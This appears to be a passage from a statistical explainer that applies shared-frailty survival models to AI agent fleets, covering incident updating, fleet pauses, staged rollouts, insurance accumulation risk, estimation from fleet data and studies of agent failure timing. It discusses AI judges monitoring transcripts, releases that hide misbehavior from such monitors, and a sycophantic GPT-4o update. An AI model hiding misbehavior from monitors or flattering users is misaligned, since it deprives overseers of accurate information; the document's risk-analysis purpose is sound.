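The incident multiplies the estimate by 1 + θ, which is also the gamma cross-ratio, whatever its date. But the estimate falls during a long quiet period, so siblings that would look much more dangerous than average after an incident on day 3 would look much safer than average if the same incident came on day 150, because an average release would have had five incidents by then.

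The company whose first incident came in the second week, say on day 10, should expect 0.67 more incidents in the remaining 20 days if its copies are independent. It would expect the same number if there had been no incident by day 10. With θ = 2, it should expect 1.2 more after the incident, or 0.4 if there had been none. The chance of at least one incident in those 20 days is then 59% after the incident and 25% without it, compared with 49% under independence.

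Each later incident raises the estimate by a smaller factor. At θ = 2, the second multiplies it by 5/3 and the third by 7/5. The formula treats θ and the baseline hazard as known, but an operator would have to estimate both from earlier releases, and an error in the baseline would make A wrong too.

### A few flawed releases among many safe ones

The updating formula applies only to gamma frailty. Suppose instead that 5% of releases have a flaw that gives them Z = 20, and the rest have Z = 0. The mean is again 1, and the variance is 0.05 × 20² − 1 = 19. A gamma distribution with θ = 19 has the same mean and variance, and so gives the same mean and variance for the number of incidents. The two nevertheless lead to very different expectations for the 1,000 copies:

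| | 5% at Z = 20, the rest at zero | Gamma, θ = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| No incidents in a month | 95% | 85% |
| One to nine incidents | 0.025% | 11% |
| Ten or more incidents | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Expected Z at A = 0.15, no incidents | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Expected Z at A = 0.15, one incident | 20 | 5.2 |

After four and a half days, A equals 0.15 and a flawed release would have had three incidents on average, so its chance of having had none is exp(−3), or about 5%. If the fleet has had no incidents, the probability that its release is flawed has fallen from 5% to about 0.26%, and the expected frailty is 20 times this, or 0.05. The absence of incidents is weaker evidence under the gamma distribution, because it includes many releases with a low but nonzero frailty that would probably have had no incidents either.

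Under the two-point distribution, safe releases have Z = 0, so one incident shows that the release is flawed, and the estimate of Z stays at 20 even if no more incidents occur. Under the gamma distribution, the release might instead have a moderate frailty and some bad luck, so the estimate falls from 5.2 back to 1 by day 30 if no more incidents occur. A release with Z = 20 would have about 17 more incidents by day 30, though, so a month without any would be a good reason to doubt the two-point model.

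An operator should react much more strongly to a first incident if training either introduces a particular flaw or doesn't than if releases differ by degree in how prone they are to misbehave. The date of the incident matters more in the second case.

### Why more copies do not average the risk away

Adding instances makes the incident count more predictable relative to its mean, but only up to a limit, because all the instances share one frailty Z. The standard deviation of the count divided by its mean μ is √(1/μ + θ). Adding instances raises μ and shrinks 1/μ but does not change θ. Suppose 1,000 instances produce one incident on average. If the instances are independent, increasing their number to 100,000 reduces the ratio from 1 to 0.1. With θ = 2, the ratio falls only from 1.73 to 1.42, and no number of instances can bring it below √2, or about 1.41.

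If an operator splits the work equally among m releases, each with an independent draw of the frailty Z, the frailty variance for the whole fleet is θ/m. For example, if θ = 10 and the 1,000 instances are divided equally among ten releases, the average of the ten gamma frailties has a gamma distribution with variance 1. The chance of ten or more incidents in a month then falls from 2.8% with one release to 0.1%.

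Spreading the work across several releases leaves the expected number of incidents at one but raises the chance of at least one from 21% to 50%. It helps an operator who can cope with a few incidents but not with a large cluster. An operator for whom a single incident would be ruinous is better off with one release, as long as all the releases look equally risky beforehand.

The benefit also depends on the frailties being independent. Two releases might share training data, methods or a base model, so a flaw in one would make a flaw in the other more likely. If every pair of frailties has correlation ρ, the variance for the fleet is

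θ × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

With θ = 10 and ρ = 0.5, ten releases reduce the variance to 5.5, and a hundred reduce it only to about 5.05. At ρ = 1, additional releases do not reduce the variance.

Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, describes a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen that makes a similar distinction. The report calls it "concentration" when many organizations rely on one provider or model, and "correlation" when apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic. The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, so it offers expert opinion that ρ may be high but does not measure ρ.

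Measurements exist for wrong answers, which are quite different from misbehavior. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) compared the errors of many models on 27,842 test items, which gives evidence about grouping but not timing. Models often failed on the same items, but the median correlation between them fell to about zero after adjusting for item difficulty. The clusters of models that failed together barely matched the companies that developed them, so Zinner concludes that counting vendors does not show how many independent models there are.

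The near-zero correlation is encouraging for anyone who wants to diversify across models, although a later panel of ten models still showed a small positive dependence. The near-zero result also suggests that much of what models have in common may come from the task. If misbehavior worked the same way, most of the shared risk would remain when ten different releases were given the same badly designed task.

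### Pausing a fleet

After an incident, an operator can stop the offending instance or the whole fleet. In a fleet of 1,000, stopping one instance removes only a thousandth of the fleet's hazard. Under shared frailty, the incident can also be a reason to stop the other 999, depending on the fleet's exposure before the incident.

Suppose the work is worth its risks as long as the expected frailty is below 1.5. With θ = 2, the updating formula implies that the operator should pause after a first incident if it comes within 15 days, after a second if it comes within 35 days, and after a third if it comes within 55 days. An operator who always paused after the first incident would stop work unnecessarily when that incident came late, while waiting for three would delay the pause much too long if they came early.

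A pause alone provides no information about Z, because the fleet gains no exposure and d and A stay the same. The same weights therefore restart with the same expected frailty. The pause is useful if the operator investigates the incident, tightens the instances' permissions or changes the release.

Changing the release affects every instance at once. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found it sycophantic (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents). Stopping individual conversations would have left the update running in all the others.

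But a new release also has a new, unknown frailty Z. If θ = 2 and the current release has had a month without incidents, its expected frailty is 0.33. Without other information, a replacement has an expected frailty of 1, so switching would triple the expected hazard. Trout and colleagues raise a related concern that retiring a widely used model could change the risks of many businesses at once.

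Operators using the same release share its Z, so they can also learn from each other's data. Suppose a release has had ten incidents worldwide over an exposure of A = 10. With θ = 2, the expected frailty is 21/21 = 1, which is average. An operator that counted all ten incidents but only its own three days of exposure, A = 0.1, would get 21/1.2 = 17.5 and probably conclude that the release was far riskier than it is.

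Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared incident database, and their preliminary list of fields includes the model used and the dates of each incident. These records would supply d. Calculating A would also require the exposure of all the instances that had no incidents, and model providers are best placed to report that. Trout and colleagues also propose circuit breakers that would throttle or isolate whole populations of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. Shared frailty is a reason to define those populations by release, so that an incident at one company could lead to checks at others using the same release.

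### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, an operator starts a new release on a few instances and adds more if nothing goes wrong. The first stage reveals more when A is larger. At the continuing example's rate of one incident per thousand instance-months, ten instances running for a month give A = 0.01. If they cause no incidents, the expected frailty falls only to 0.98 at θ = 2 and 0.91 at θ = 10, so a pilot this small is almost useless for detecting such rare events.

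Pilots work better if the danger comes from a few badly flawed releases. A month-long pilot of a hundred instances, with A = 0.1, would produce at least one incident in 86% of releases with Z = 20.

If the baseline hazard is constant, 1,000 instances would reach the same A in three days. Stopping at the first incident would then limit the damage equally well for either fleet size, if the operator noticed the incident immediately. A small first stage helps when the operator notices late. With Z = 20, a fleet of 1,000 has about two incidents every three days, so an operator that takes three days to notice the first one should expect about two more in the meantime, compared with 0.2 for a fleet of 100.

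A short trial of a large fleet can also be uninformative when the hazard isn't constant. If misbehavior usually comes late in a run, as it did in Irregular's tests, 1,000 instances that each stop early would add very little to A, however many hours they ran in total. The first stage should therefore include some instances that run as long as those in the full deployment will.

### Accumulation risk for insurers

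Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the possibility that many policies suffer losses from a common cause. Under the negative binomial distribution, this makes a large portfolio expensive to insure. Suppose an insurer expects ten claims a year, each from a separate AI incident, and wants enough capital for all but the worst 1% of years. It needs capital for 18 claims if the incidents are independent, but for 68 if every customer uses the same release and θ = 2.

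Adding customers does little to reduce the capital needed per expected claim when they all share one release. With ten times as many customers, the insurer expects 100 claims. If claims are independent, it needs capital to cover 124, and the requirement per expected claim falls from 1.8 to 1.24. With one shared release, it needs capital to cover about 665, and the requirement per expected claim falls only from 6.8 to 6.65. Dividing the larger portfolio equally among three releases with independent frailties would lower the total to about 380.

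Trout and colleagues estimate that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. They name two things that reduce the risk within a provider. A provider usually offers several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. Backups are less useful against misbehavior than against outages, because an operator has to notice a problem before switching. Outages are obvious, but Trout and colleagues observe that a failing agent may continue to look healthy.

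Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, examined the public descriptions of 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions. None covered the accumulated losses that one model could cause across many insured companies. They argue that dependence on a few models violates a basic condition of insurance, which is that losses be largely independent. They also argue that few customers would pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case. Their evidence comes from what insurers advertise and includes no data on how often models misbehave.

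Leung and colleagues' argument covers both shared frailty and common shocks. Their examples of common shocks include a security vulnerability in the systems that serve a model and a regulator's decision to withdraw it, either of which could affect every customer at about the same time. A release with a high frailty Z would instead produce a steady excess of claims throughout the year.

The distinction matters for catastrophe bonds, which transfer extreme losses to investors when a specified trigger occurs. Leung and colleagues list an outage, a rollback, a suspension and a threshold number of claims as possible triggers. An unidentified frail release could keep causing claims without an outage, rollback or suspension, so only the claims threshold would protect the insurer.

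Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently manage accumulation mainly by excluding some losses and keeping policy limits low, in the tens of millions of dollars. A limit caps each customer's claim but not the number of customers who claim. Leung and colleagues think customers can already feasibly use more than one provider, and they consider this favorable "if second-source capacity is real rather than nominal". Under shared frailty, a second source would be nominal if its frailty were almost perfectly correlated with the first source's, even if it came from a different company and ran in a different data center.

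An insurer can calculate its accumulation risk only if it knows how many of its expected claims depend on each release. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks even the share of deployed agents that rely on the same three providers. That figure would still be too coarse, because one provider may offer several releases with different frailties.

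## Estimating the model from fleet data

The examples so far assumed that θ and the baseline hazard were known. In practice, an operator has to estimate both from the records of earlier releases, including the records of instances that never misbehaved.

### The data table

Each row of the table covers a period in which one instance's conditions stayed the same. Times are in hours since that instance's launch, and the entries are invented.

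| Release | Deployment | Instance | Start | End | Event | Reason for ending | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Coding | 1 | 0 | 12 | 1 | Misbehavior | Yes |
| R1 | Coding | 2 | 0 | 21 | 0 | Fleet paused | Yes |
| R1 | Support | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Access changed | No |
| R1 | Support | 3 | 6 | 30 | 0 | Task finished | Yes |
| R2 | Coding | 4 | 14 | 40 | 0 | Study closed | Yes |

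Instance 3 has two rows because it gained internet access at hour 6. Instance 4 enters at hour 14 because logging started late. Balan describes the same layout (start time, stop time, event indicator and fixed features), which most survival software accepts. The basic formula does not use the reason for ending, but an analyst needs it to judge whether the censoring is harmless.

### The likelihood of one release

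The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under given parameter values, and most fitting methods look for the values that maximize it. For a known Z, an instance that misbehaves contributes its probability of having no event before that time, multiplied by its hazard at that time. A censored instance contributes only its probability of having no event before censoring.

Let d be the number of events in a release and H the total cumulative hazard of its instances with Z set to 1 (called A in the fleet examples). Multiplying the contributions of all the instances gives Zᵈ exp(−ZH), times the baseline hazards at the event times. Averaging over gamma frailty then gives

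L = ∏ h₀(t) exp(βx) × Γ(1/θ + d)/Γ(1/θ) × θᵈ × (1 + θH)^(−(1/θ + d))

The product runs over the release's d events. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of L over all releases.

The two middle factors multiply out to 1 × (1 + θ) × (1 + 2θ) × … × (1 + (d − 1)θ). If θ is positive, each further incident in the same release is therefore less surprising than the one before.

Suppose three releases have equal exposure and have had 0, 1 and 11 incidents. If the baseline hazard is constant, its best estimate gives each release an H of 4, the average number of incidents per release. The likelihood is highest when θ is about 2.3, where the data are about 300 times as probable as at θ = 0.

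### Three ways to fit it

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm treats the frailties as missing data and alternates between two steps. The first step estimates each release's frailty from the current parameters, using the earlier formula (1 + θd)/(1 + θH). The second treats those estimates as known and refits the baseline, β and θ. In the three-release example, starting from θ = 1, the first step gives frailties of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4. The second step leaves the baseline unchanged and raises θ to about 1.4. Further rounds bring it to 2.3. (The update of θ also uses the expected logarithm of each frailty, which has its own formula.)

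Penalized likelihood instead treats the logarithm of each frailty as an ordinary parameter and penalizes values far from zero. A small θ means a heavy penalty, which keeps the estimated frailties close together. According to Balan, this is usually the fastest method if the analyst does not assume a shape for the baseline hazard, but it is hard to extend beyond gamma and lognormal frailty.

*A Comparison of Parameter Estimation Methods for Shared Frailty Models* (Wu, Feng and Li, 2023) tested six programs on simulated data. With 800 subjects, a penalized-likelihood program took less than a tenth of a second, while the slowest program took almost four minutes. Small, heavily censored samples were a bigger problem than speed. With ten groups of ten and 80% of subjects censored, the EM program reached a usable answer in only 57% of data sets. Fleet data would be far more heavily censored because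 misbehavior is so rare. With a constant baseline and no changing features, an operator can avoid much of the difficulty by reducing the table to one incident count and one total exposure per release. The model then becomes the negative binomial distribution used for incident counts.

Bayesian sampling starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of θ are plausible before seeing the data. A program then draws thousands of combinations of θ, baseline and frailties in proportion to their probability given the prior and the data. The main advantage is that predictions for the next release account for the uncertainty about θ. *Bayesian frailty modeling of correlated survival data with application to under-five mortality* (Alotaibi, Rezk and Guure, 2020) fits gamma frailty models this way to child deaths in 12 West African countries. The groups are regions, split into urban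 and rural parts in most countries. The number of groups per country ranges from 8 in Sierra Leone to 26 in Burkina Faso, and a developer might have a similar number of releases.

### Testing whether θ is zero

An operator may first want to know whether releases differ at all. The usual likelihood ratio test compares twice the difference in log-likelihood between the best θ and θ = 0 with a chi-squared distribution. But θ is a variance and cannot be negative, so zero lies on the boundary of its range. If θ is zero, about half of all large samples give an estimate of exactly zero and a test statistic of zero. The p-value is therefore half the usual one, and the 5% threshold drops from 3.84 to 2.71.

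In the three-release example, the statistic is 11.4, which gives a p-value of about 1 in 2,700. This p-value is an approximation that assumes many groups, but an exact check is easy here. If each of the 12 incidents were equally likely to fall in any of the three releases, a split at least as uneven as 0, 1 and 11 would occur about once in 7,000 times. The releases almost certainly differ, but the data give only a rough estimate of how much. The 95% interval for θ, based on how quickly the likelihood falls on either side of its peak, runs from about 0.3 to 20.

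Intervals that add and subtract a multiple of the standard error are worse, because the estimates of θ are skewed. Wu and colleagues found that, with ten groups of 40 and 20% censoring, nominal 95% intervals from the EM program contained the true value only 65% of the time. Calculating them on a logarithmic scale raised this to 78%. In *A simulation study of the estimation quality in the double-Cox model*, Begun and Kulinskaya (2022) recommend likelihood-based intervals like the one above, which contained the true value about 92% of the time with ten groups.

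A positive estimate can also be spurious. Balan and Putter (2019), in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, simulated data with no frailty but with a known feature whose effect changed over time. The fitted models still produced a positive frailty variance, which shrank toward zero as the groups grew larger. Large fleets therefore offer some protection against this error.

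### Why the number of releases sets the limit

Large fleets improve the precision of θ much less, because all instances of a release share one draw of Z, and a single draw contains no information about a variance. Suppose an operator has records from a million instances of one release, with 500 incidents. A high frailty with a low baseline hazard could produce the same data as a low frailty with a high baseline hazard. For any θ, the likelihood is highest when the baseline makes H equal to 500. With H fixed at 500, the likelihood falls as θ rises, so the maximum likelihood estimate of θ is always zero.

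Simulations show the same limit with several groups. Begun and Kulinskaya set the true variance to 2 and divided uncensored subjects among ten groups. The average estimate was about 0.3 too low with either 300 or 10,000 subjects. With 100 groups, the error was between 0.01 and 0.03. Monaco, Gorfine and Hsu (2017), in *General Semiparametric Shared Frailty Model Estimation and Simulation with frailtySurv*, used 300 groups of only two subjects each, and their estimates of a true variance of 2 averaged 1.98.

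In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the standard deviation of the estimates across data sets was 0.35 with 10 groups of 10 and 0.37 with 10 groups of 40, but only 0.16 with 40 groups of 10. The printed formula for generating the data appears to contain an error, so this comparison is safer to use than the paper's bias figures.

For releases, the number of incidents matters as well as the number of groups. The next table gives the approximate range that would contain 95% of estimates if the true θ were 2. It assumes gamma frailty, equal exposure for every release and a constant baseline that the analyst must also estimate.

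| Expected incidents in an average release | 6 releases | 60 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 20 | 1.0 to 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 7.8 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 2.7 |

Sixty releases with about one incident each give a more precise estimate than six releases with unlimited data. The ranges come from a large-sample approximation, so they are rough for six releases, and the estimate from six releases would also tend to be too low.

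Adding instances to each group helps when most groups have almost no events. *The shared weighted Lindley frailty model for cluster failure time data* (2022) reports a simulation of 396 groups, about half with a single member, in which doubling the size of each group improved the variance estimate more than doubling the number of groups did. A group of one provides no information about how members resemble each other, and a release with an expected incident count of 0.01 provides almost none, however many instances it has.

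Statisticians can partly correct the downward bias. *Impact of model misspecification in shared frailty survival models* (2018) suggests using restricted maximum likelihood when there are few groups. This method accounts for the fact that the other parameters are also estimated. Begun and Kulinskaya point out that no such method exists for gamma frailty, so using restricted maximum likelihood would mean switching to another distribution, such as the lognormal.

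With only six releases, the prior has to limit how much releases can plausibly differ. In the three-release example, with the baseline held fixed, the likelihood falls only in proportion to 1/θ² when θ is large. A flat prior over all positive values of θ would therefore give θ an infinite posterior mean. The analyst also has to decide beforehand whether some releases might be immune.

### Pauses and other selection

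Operators will often pause a whole fleet after an incident, which censors every other instance of the release. Balan states that this censoring is harmless as long as it does not depend on the frailty, given the known features and the events recorded so far. A pause triggered by a recorded incident meets this condition. The incident is already in d and the exposure up to the pause is in H, so the group likelihood remains correct.

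An analysis that ignores groups gives a biased estimate from the same data. Suppose many operators each run 1,000 instances of a different release, with θ = 2 and an average of one expected incident per fleet per month. Each operator permanently pauses its fleet at the first incident. About 42% of the fleets have an incident within the month, and the average fleet runs for 0.73 months. Dividing incidents by exposure gives 0.58 incidents per fleet-month, although the true average is 1. The estimate is too low because the pauses remove instances when a sibling's incident has shown them to be riskier than average, so the safer releases supply most of the remaining exposure.

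Pausing loses information even when the analysis is correct. If every fleet stops at its first incident, each release supplies just one time, either to an incident or to the end of the study. Frailty then becomes hard to distinguish from a declining baseline hazard, as with ungrouped data. Varying fleet sizes or starting dates would help, but letting some fleets continue in a sandbox, where misbehavior can do no damage, would help much more.

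Both analyses are biased when an operator pauses a release because of unrecorded suspicions. Suppose an operator pauses a release with no incidents when H is 0.1, because several transcripts looked odd. With θ = 2, the updating formula gives an expected frailty of 0.83, slightly safer than average, because the likelihood leaves out the evidence of danger that the pause provides. If such warning signs depend on the same frailty and are as common as incidents, the sign should count as an event and the exposure should count twice, once for each kind of event. The expected frailty is then 3/1.4, or about 2.1.

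A medical study suggests how large this bias could be. *Improving the evaluation of COPD exacerbation treatment effects* simulated flare-ups of a chronic lung disease in patients who could drop out of a trial. When dropout was strongly tied to a patient's risk, the frailty variance was high, and treatment halved the dropout rate, a shared frailty model estimated a hazard ratio of 0.67 instead of the true 0.6. This made the treatment look less effective than it was. A safeguard that made transcripts look less suspicious could produce the same error, because operators would pause fewer of the frail releases that had it. The best remedy is to record every suspicion as a separate kind of event and model it together with misbehavior. A fixed rule for pausing would also help if it used only recorded information.

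Selection can also occur before the data begin. If a developer deploys only releases that passed a test without incident, the deployed releases are less frail than average. With θ = 2 and a test exposure of H₀ = 0.5, their mean frailty is 0.5. Under gamma frailty, the variance of their frailty divided by the squared mean is still θ, so identical tests lower the estimated baseline but do not bias the estimate of θ. If the tests differed between releases, the analyst should include the test in H and divide each release's likelihood by its chance of passing, (1 + θH₀)^(−1/θ). Balan warns that some software packages calculate the wrong likelihood for such late entry.

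### Late, missed and false detections

Operators may discover an incident weeks after it happens. The table should record when the action occurred rather than when it was discovered, but recent exposure will still look safer than it was. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days, an operator knows about only 37% of the incidents from the past 30 days. This can make the newest releases look safer than older ones even when they are not. Ending the analysis 90 days before the present would reduce this bias, because operators would know about at least 95% of the incidents before that date.

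If the monitor misses the same share of rare incidents in every release, the estimated baseline falls in proportion, but the estimate of θ stays the same on average. For example, a monitor that catches 60% of these incidents gives an estimated baseline that is 60% of the true one. The estimate of θ is less precise only because there are fewer incidents to work with.

The problem is more serious if the share of incidents caught differs between releases. Suppose the monitor catches 10% of incidents in a release with Z = 1.8, which hides its misbehavior well, and 90% in a release with Z = 0.2, which hides it poorly. Both have a recorded frailty of 0.18, so they look equally safe although one is nine times as dangerous. Uneven detection can also make equally dangerous releases look different. If the monitor catches 90% of incidents in half of them and 30% in the rest, the estimated θ will be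 0.25.

Many evaluations use another AI model as a judge to find misbehavior in transcripts. Suppose real incidents occur in 1 of 23,500 runs, as in Anthropic's first review, and the judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless runs. A million runs then produce about 38 correct flags and 100 false ones. If the false flags are equally common in every release, they dilute the real differences between releases, and a true θ of 2 is estimated as 0.15. If the judge wrongly flags one release more often because of its writing style, the false flags could create differences where none exist.

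People could check all 138 flags from a million runs and remove the false ones. Measuring the misses is harder, because a random sample of unflagged transcripts would almost never contain an incident. An operator could plant transcripts with known misbehavior, written in the style of each release, and count how many the judge flags. The same version of the judge should review every release. If the developer updates the judge partway through, the new version needs to review the old transcripts too, or the update will look like a change in the models.

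### Nested and changing frailties

Instances of a release may also share a deployment. A nested model gives each deployment within a release a second frailty W, so the hazard is Z × W × h₀(t) exp(βx). If W also averages 1 and is independent of Z, the cross-ratio for two instances of the same release starts at 1 + θ when they are in different deployments and at (1 + θ)(1 + θ_W) when they share one, where θ and θ_W are the variances of Z and W.

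Suppose θ = 0.5 and θ_W = 1, so the cross-ratios are 1.5 and 3. If every release ran in only one deployment, an analyst who grouped instances by release would see only the cross-ratio of 3 and estimate a frailty variance of 2, most of which would come from the deployments. Separating release and deployment effects requires releases that ran in several deployments and, ideally, deployments that ran several releases.

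The model could in principle include a third frailty for each instance, but first events provide little information about it. Each instance has at most one first event, so differences between instances look like a decline in the baseline hazard. Estimating this frailty would require repeated events or repeated runs from the same starting state.

*Non-parametric frailty Cox models for hierarchical time-to-event data* describes an alternative to the gamma distribution in which frailty takes one of a few separate values. The model estimates which groups share each value. Applied to releases, it could show whether they fall into distinct types, such as flawed and sound, although a few dozen releases would probably support at most two or three types.

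Frailty may also change over time, for example if a provider changes a hidden instruction or users discover a prompt that reliably causes misbehavior. *TimeDepFrail* (Ragni, Romani and Masci, 2025) provides software for a model that divides the study into intervals. Each group's frailty is the sum of a constant part and a part drawn afresh in each interval, and this sum averages 1. The paper applies the model to students dropping out of an Italian university, grouped by faculty.

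In such a model, old incidents are weaker evidence about the present than recent ones. Suppose the constant part has a variance of 0.5 and the changing part a variance of 1.5. The cross-ratio then starts at 3 for two instances that run in the same interval and at 1.5 for two that run in different intervals. For fleet data, the intervals should follow the calendar rather than each instance's age, since an update reaches old and new instances on the same day.

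This flexibility requires a lot of data. With 12 monthly intervals and one known feature, the model has 27 parameters, far too many for six releases. If the operator knows the date of an update, it is simpler to start a new row in the table at that date and treat the update as a known feature, or to count the updated system as a new release.

### A minimal study

A controlled study could estimate θ by running about 20 releases in each of four test scenarios, with the same tools, permissions and definition of misbehavior throughout. The researchers would include the scenario as a covariate so that differences between scenarios did not count toward θ. They would run everything in a sandbox so that an incident in one instance would not require pausing the others.

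If an average release misbehaves in 1% of runs, 125 runs per scenario would give each release about five expected incidents. The study would need 10,000 runs and produce about 100 incidents, enough for a rough estimate of how the baseline hazard changes during a run. Every run should have the same limit, long enough to include late incidents like those in Irregular's tests. The judge's error rates would need to be checked separately for each release.

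Under the approximation used in the table, a true θ of 2 would give estimates between about 0.9 and 4.2, and the study would detect a θ of 0.3 more than four times in five. At the misbehavior rate in Anthropic's first review, the same precision would take about 2.35 million runs, so scenarios that provoke misbehavior more often need far fewer runs. But releases might differ more or less under provocation than in ordinary work, so a smaller sample of ordinary runs would be a useful check.

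Finding 20 suitable releases may be the hardest part. Versions built on one base model may not be independent draws of Z, so the researchers should include releases from several developers and base models and record which ones are related. A single developer could create more releases by repeating the last stage of training with different random seeds, but θ would then measure only the differences that arise in that stage.

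## Experiments on when agents fail during a run

Most experiments on when agents fail during a run measure failed tasks or inconsistent answers rather than misbehavior. They are still relevant because a frailty model needs a baseline hazard, and because they show how hard it is to distinguish agents whose risk falls during a run from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Only a few studies measure when agents take unsafe actions.

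### Ord's constant hazard and its revision

METR tests agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a human would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2025 Ord showed that a constant rate of failure per human-minute could explain METR's results. The success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This pattern would occur if tasks consisted of many equally risky steps and a failure at any step ruined the whole task.

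In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, with leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9. The estimate for humans was about 0.37. The next table applies these shapes to agents that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

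| Shape k | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 20% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 31% |

Ord accepted Hamilton's conclusion in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, so progress came almost entirely from a longer time scale.

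The Weibull curve does not clearly fit the data better than METR's log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. According to Ord, the log-logistic fits slightly better, but the two curves give very different predictions for very short tasks. The Weibull's 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

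### Why a falling curve may not mean a falling hazard

METR's curve compares success on one-hour tasks with success on different, four-hour tasks, and doesn't follow agents through a task. Treating the difference as the hazard between the first and fourth hours requires assuming that tasks are equally hard per human-minute, and that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task.

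If tasks differ in difficulty, pooling them can make the hazard appear to fall, as it did with Proschan's aircraft. Ord acknowledged this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In November 2026, Zhao treated a task's difficulty as the frailty Z and showed that the curve rules out little.

The positive stable distribution gives the simplest example. Its pooled survival is exp(−H^α), so a Weibull shape of k within tasks becomes αk in the pooled data. With α = 0.6, a constant hazard within tasks therefore gives a pooled shape of 0.6. With α = 0.3, a within-task shape of 2 gives the same pooled curve, so the pooled hazard can fall even when the hazard in every run rises in proportion to elapsed time.

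Zhao proves that the pooled shape is only a lower limit on the within-task shape, and that the same is true of β for the log-logistic curve. Hamilton's estimates are therefore compatible with falling, constant and rising hazards. In one of Zhao's simulations, tasks varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, and the fitted shape was 0.53. Someone who saw only that estimate would wrongly conclude that agents became more reliable as they worked. The human estimate of 0.37 is open to the same doubt, and it may also reflect differences in ability between people.

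### What repeated runs add

METR ran most tasks several times with the same model, and the repeated runs provide information that the curve lacks. In the frailty model, two runs of a task of length t both succeed with probability exp(−2ZH₀(t)), where H₀ is the baseline cumulative hazard. A single run would have the same chance of success on a task with the same frailty Z and twice the baseline cumulative hazard.

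That second task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the first, where k is the shape parameter. It is twice as long if the hazard is constant (k = 1), 1.4 times as long if k = 2, and 2.4 times as long if k = 0.8. An analyst can therefore estimate k by measuring how far the success curve for pairs lies from the curve for single runs.

For example, suppose the single-run curve is log-logistic with β = 0.8. On tasks at the 50% horizon, two runs of the same task both succeed 33% of the time if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1, and 43% if k = 2, although the single-run curve is the same in all three cases. Close agreement between runs means that tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and that these differences account for more of the apparent fall in the hazard.

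Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, about 60% of the sets would have done so.

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. None of the main analyses found significant evidence that any model's hazard falls within a task. Many found significant evidence that it rises for frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the basic analysis, the estimated hazard rose significantly for all five frontier models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of k was about 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.4.

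The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people rather than estimated, none of the ten frontier models in the newer data had a significantly rising hazard. Runs launched together might also share a technical problem, which would make their outcomes match more often and raise the estimate of k. When the comparison was limited to runs from different batches, the results stayed significant for all five models in the older data, but for only three of the five that could be tested in the newer data.

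These results are relevant to both timing and grouping, but the event is task failure and runs are grouped by task. They do not show how much releases differ, or whether an agent becomes more likely to misbehave as it works.

### When a longer task changes the early steps

Repeated runs correct for differences in difficulty between tasks, but they do not test the assumption that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. To test it, Zhao gave a model arithmetic problems in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem.

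In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. Two further experiments with new problems also found lower reliability on identical steps when the task was longer. In a fourth experiment, with another small open model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the length from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 steps by 32 percentage points.

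On Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the effect, and asking for more steps also seemed to matter.

If longer tasks are harder from the start, success falls faster with length, and an analyst who assumes they are equally hard at the start will overestimate how fast the hazard rises within a run. Zhao found signs of this bias in the arithmetic experiments. In one comparison, the estimated shape parameter was 7.45 when the analysis used only final outcomes and 4.20 when it followed runs of the same length. The frontier results on METR's data could have the same bias.

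The next table summarizes what Zhao shows that each kind of data can establish.

| Data | What an analyst can learn |
|---|---|
| Success rates on tasks of different lengths | A lower limit on the within-task shape |
| Several runs of each task | The shape itself, if the frailty model and the prefix assumption both hold |
| Results at a fixed step, on tasks with matching early steps | Whether early success has the same distribution in long and short tasks |
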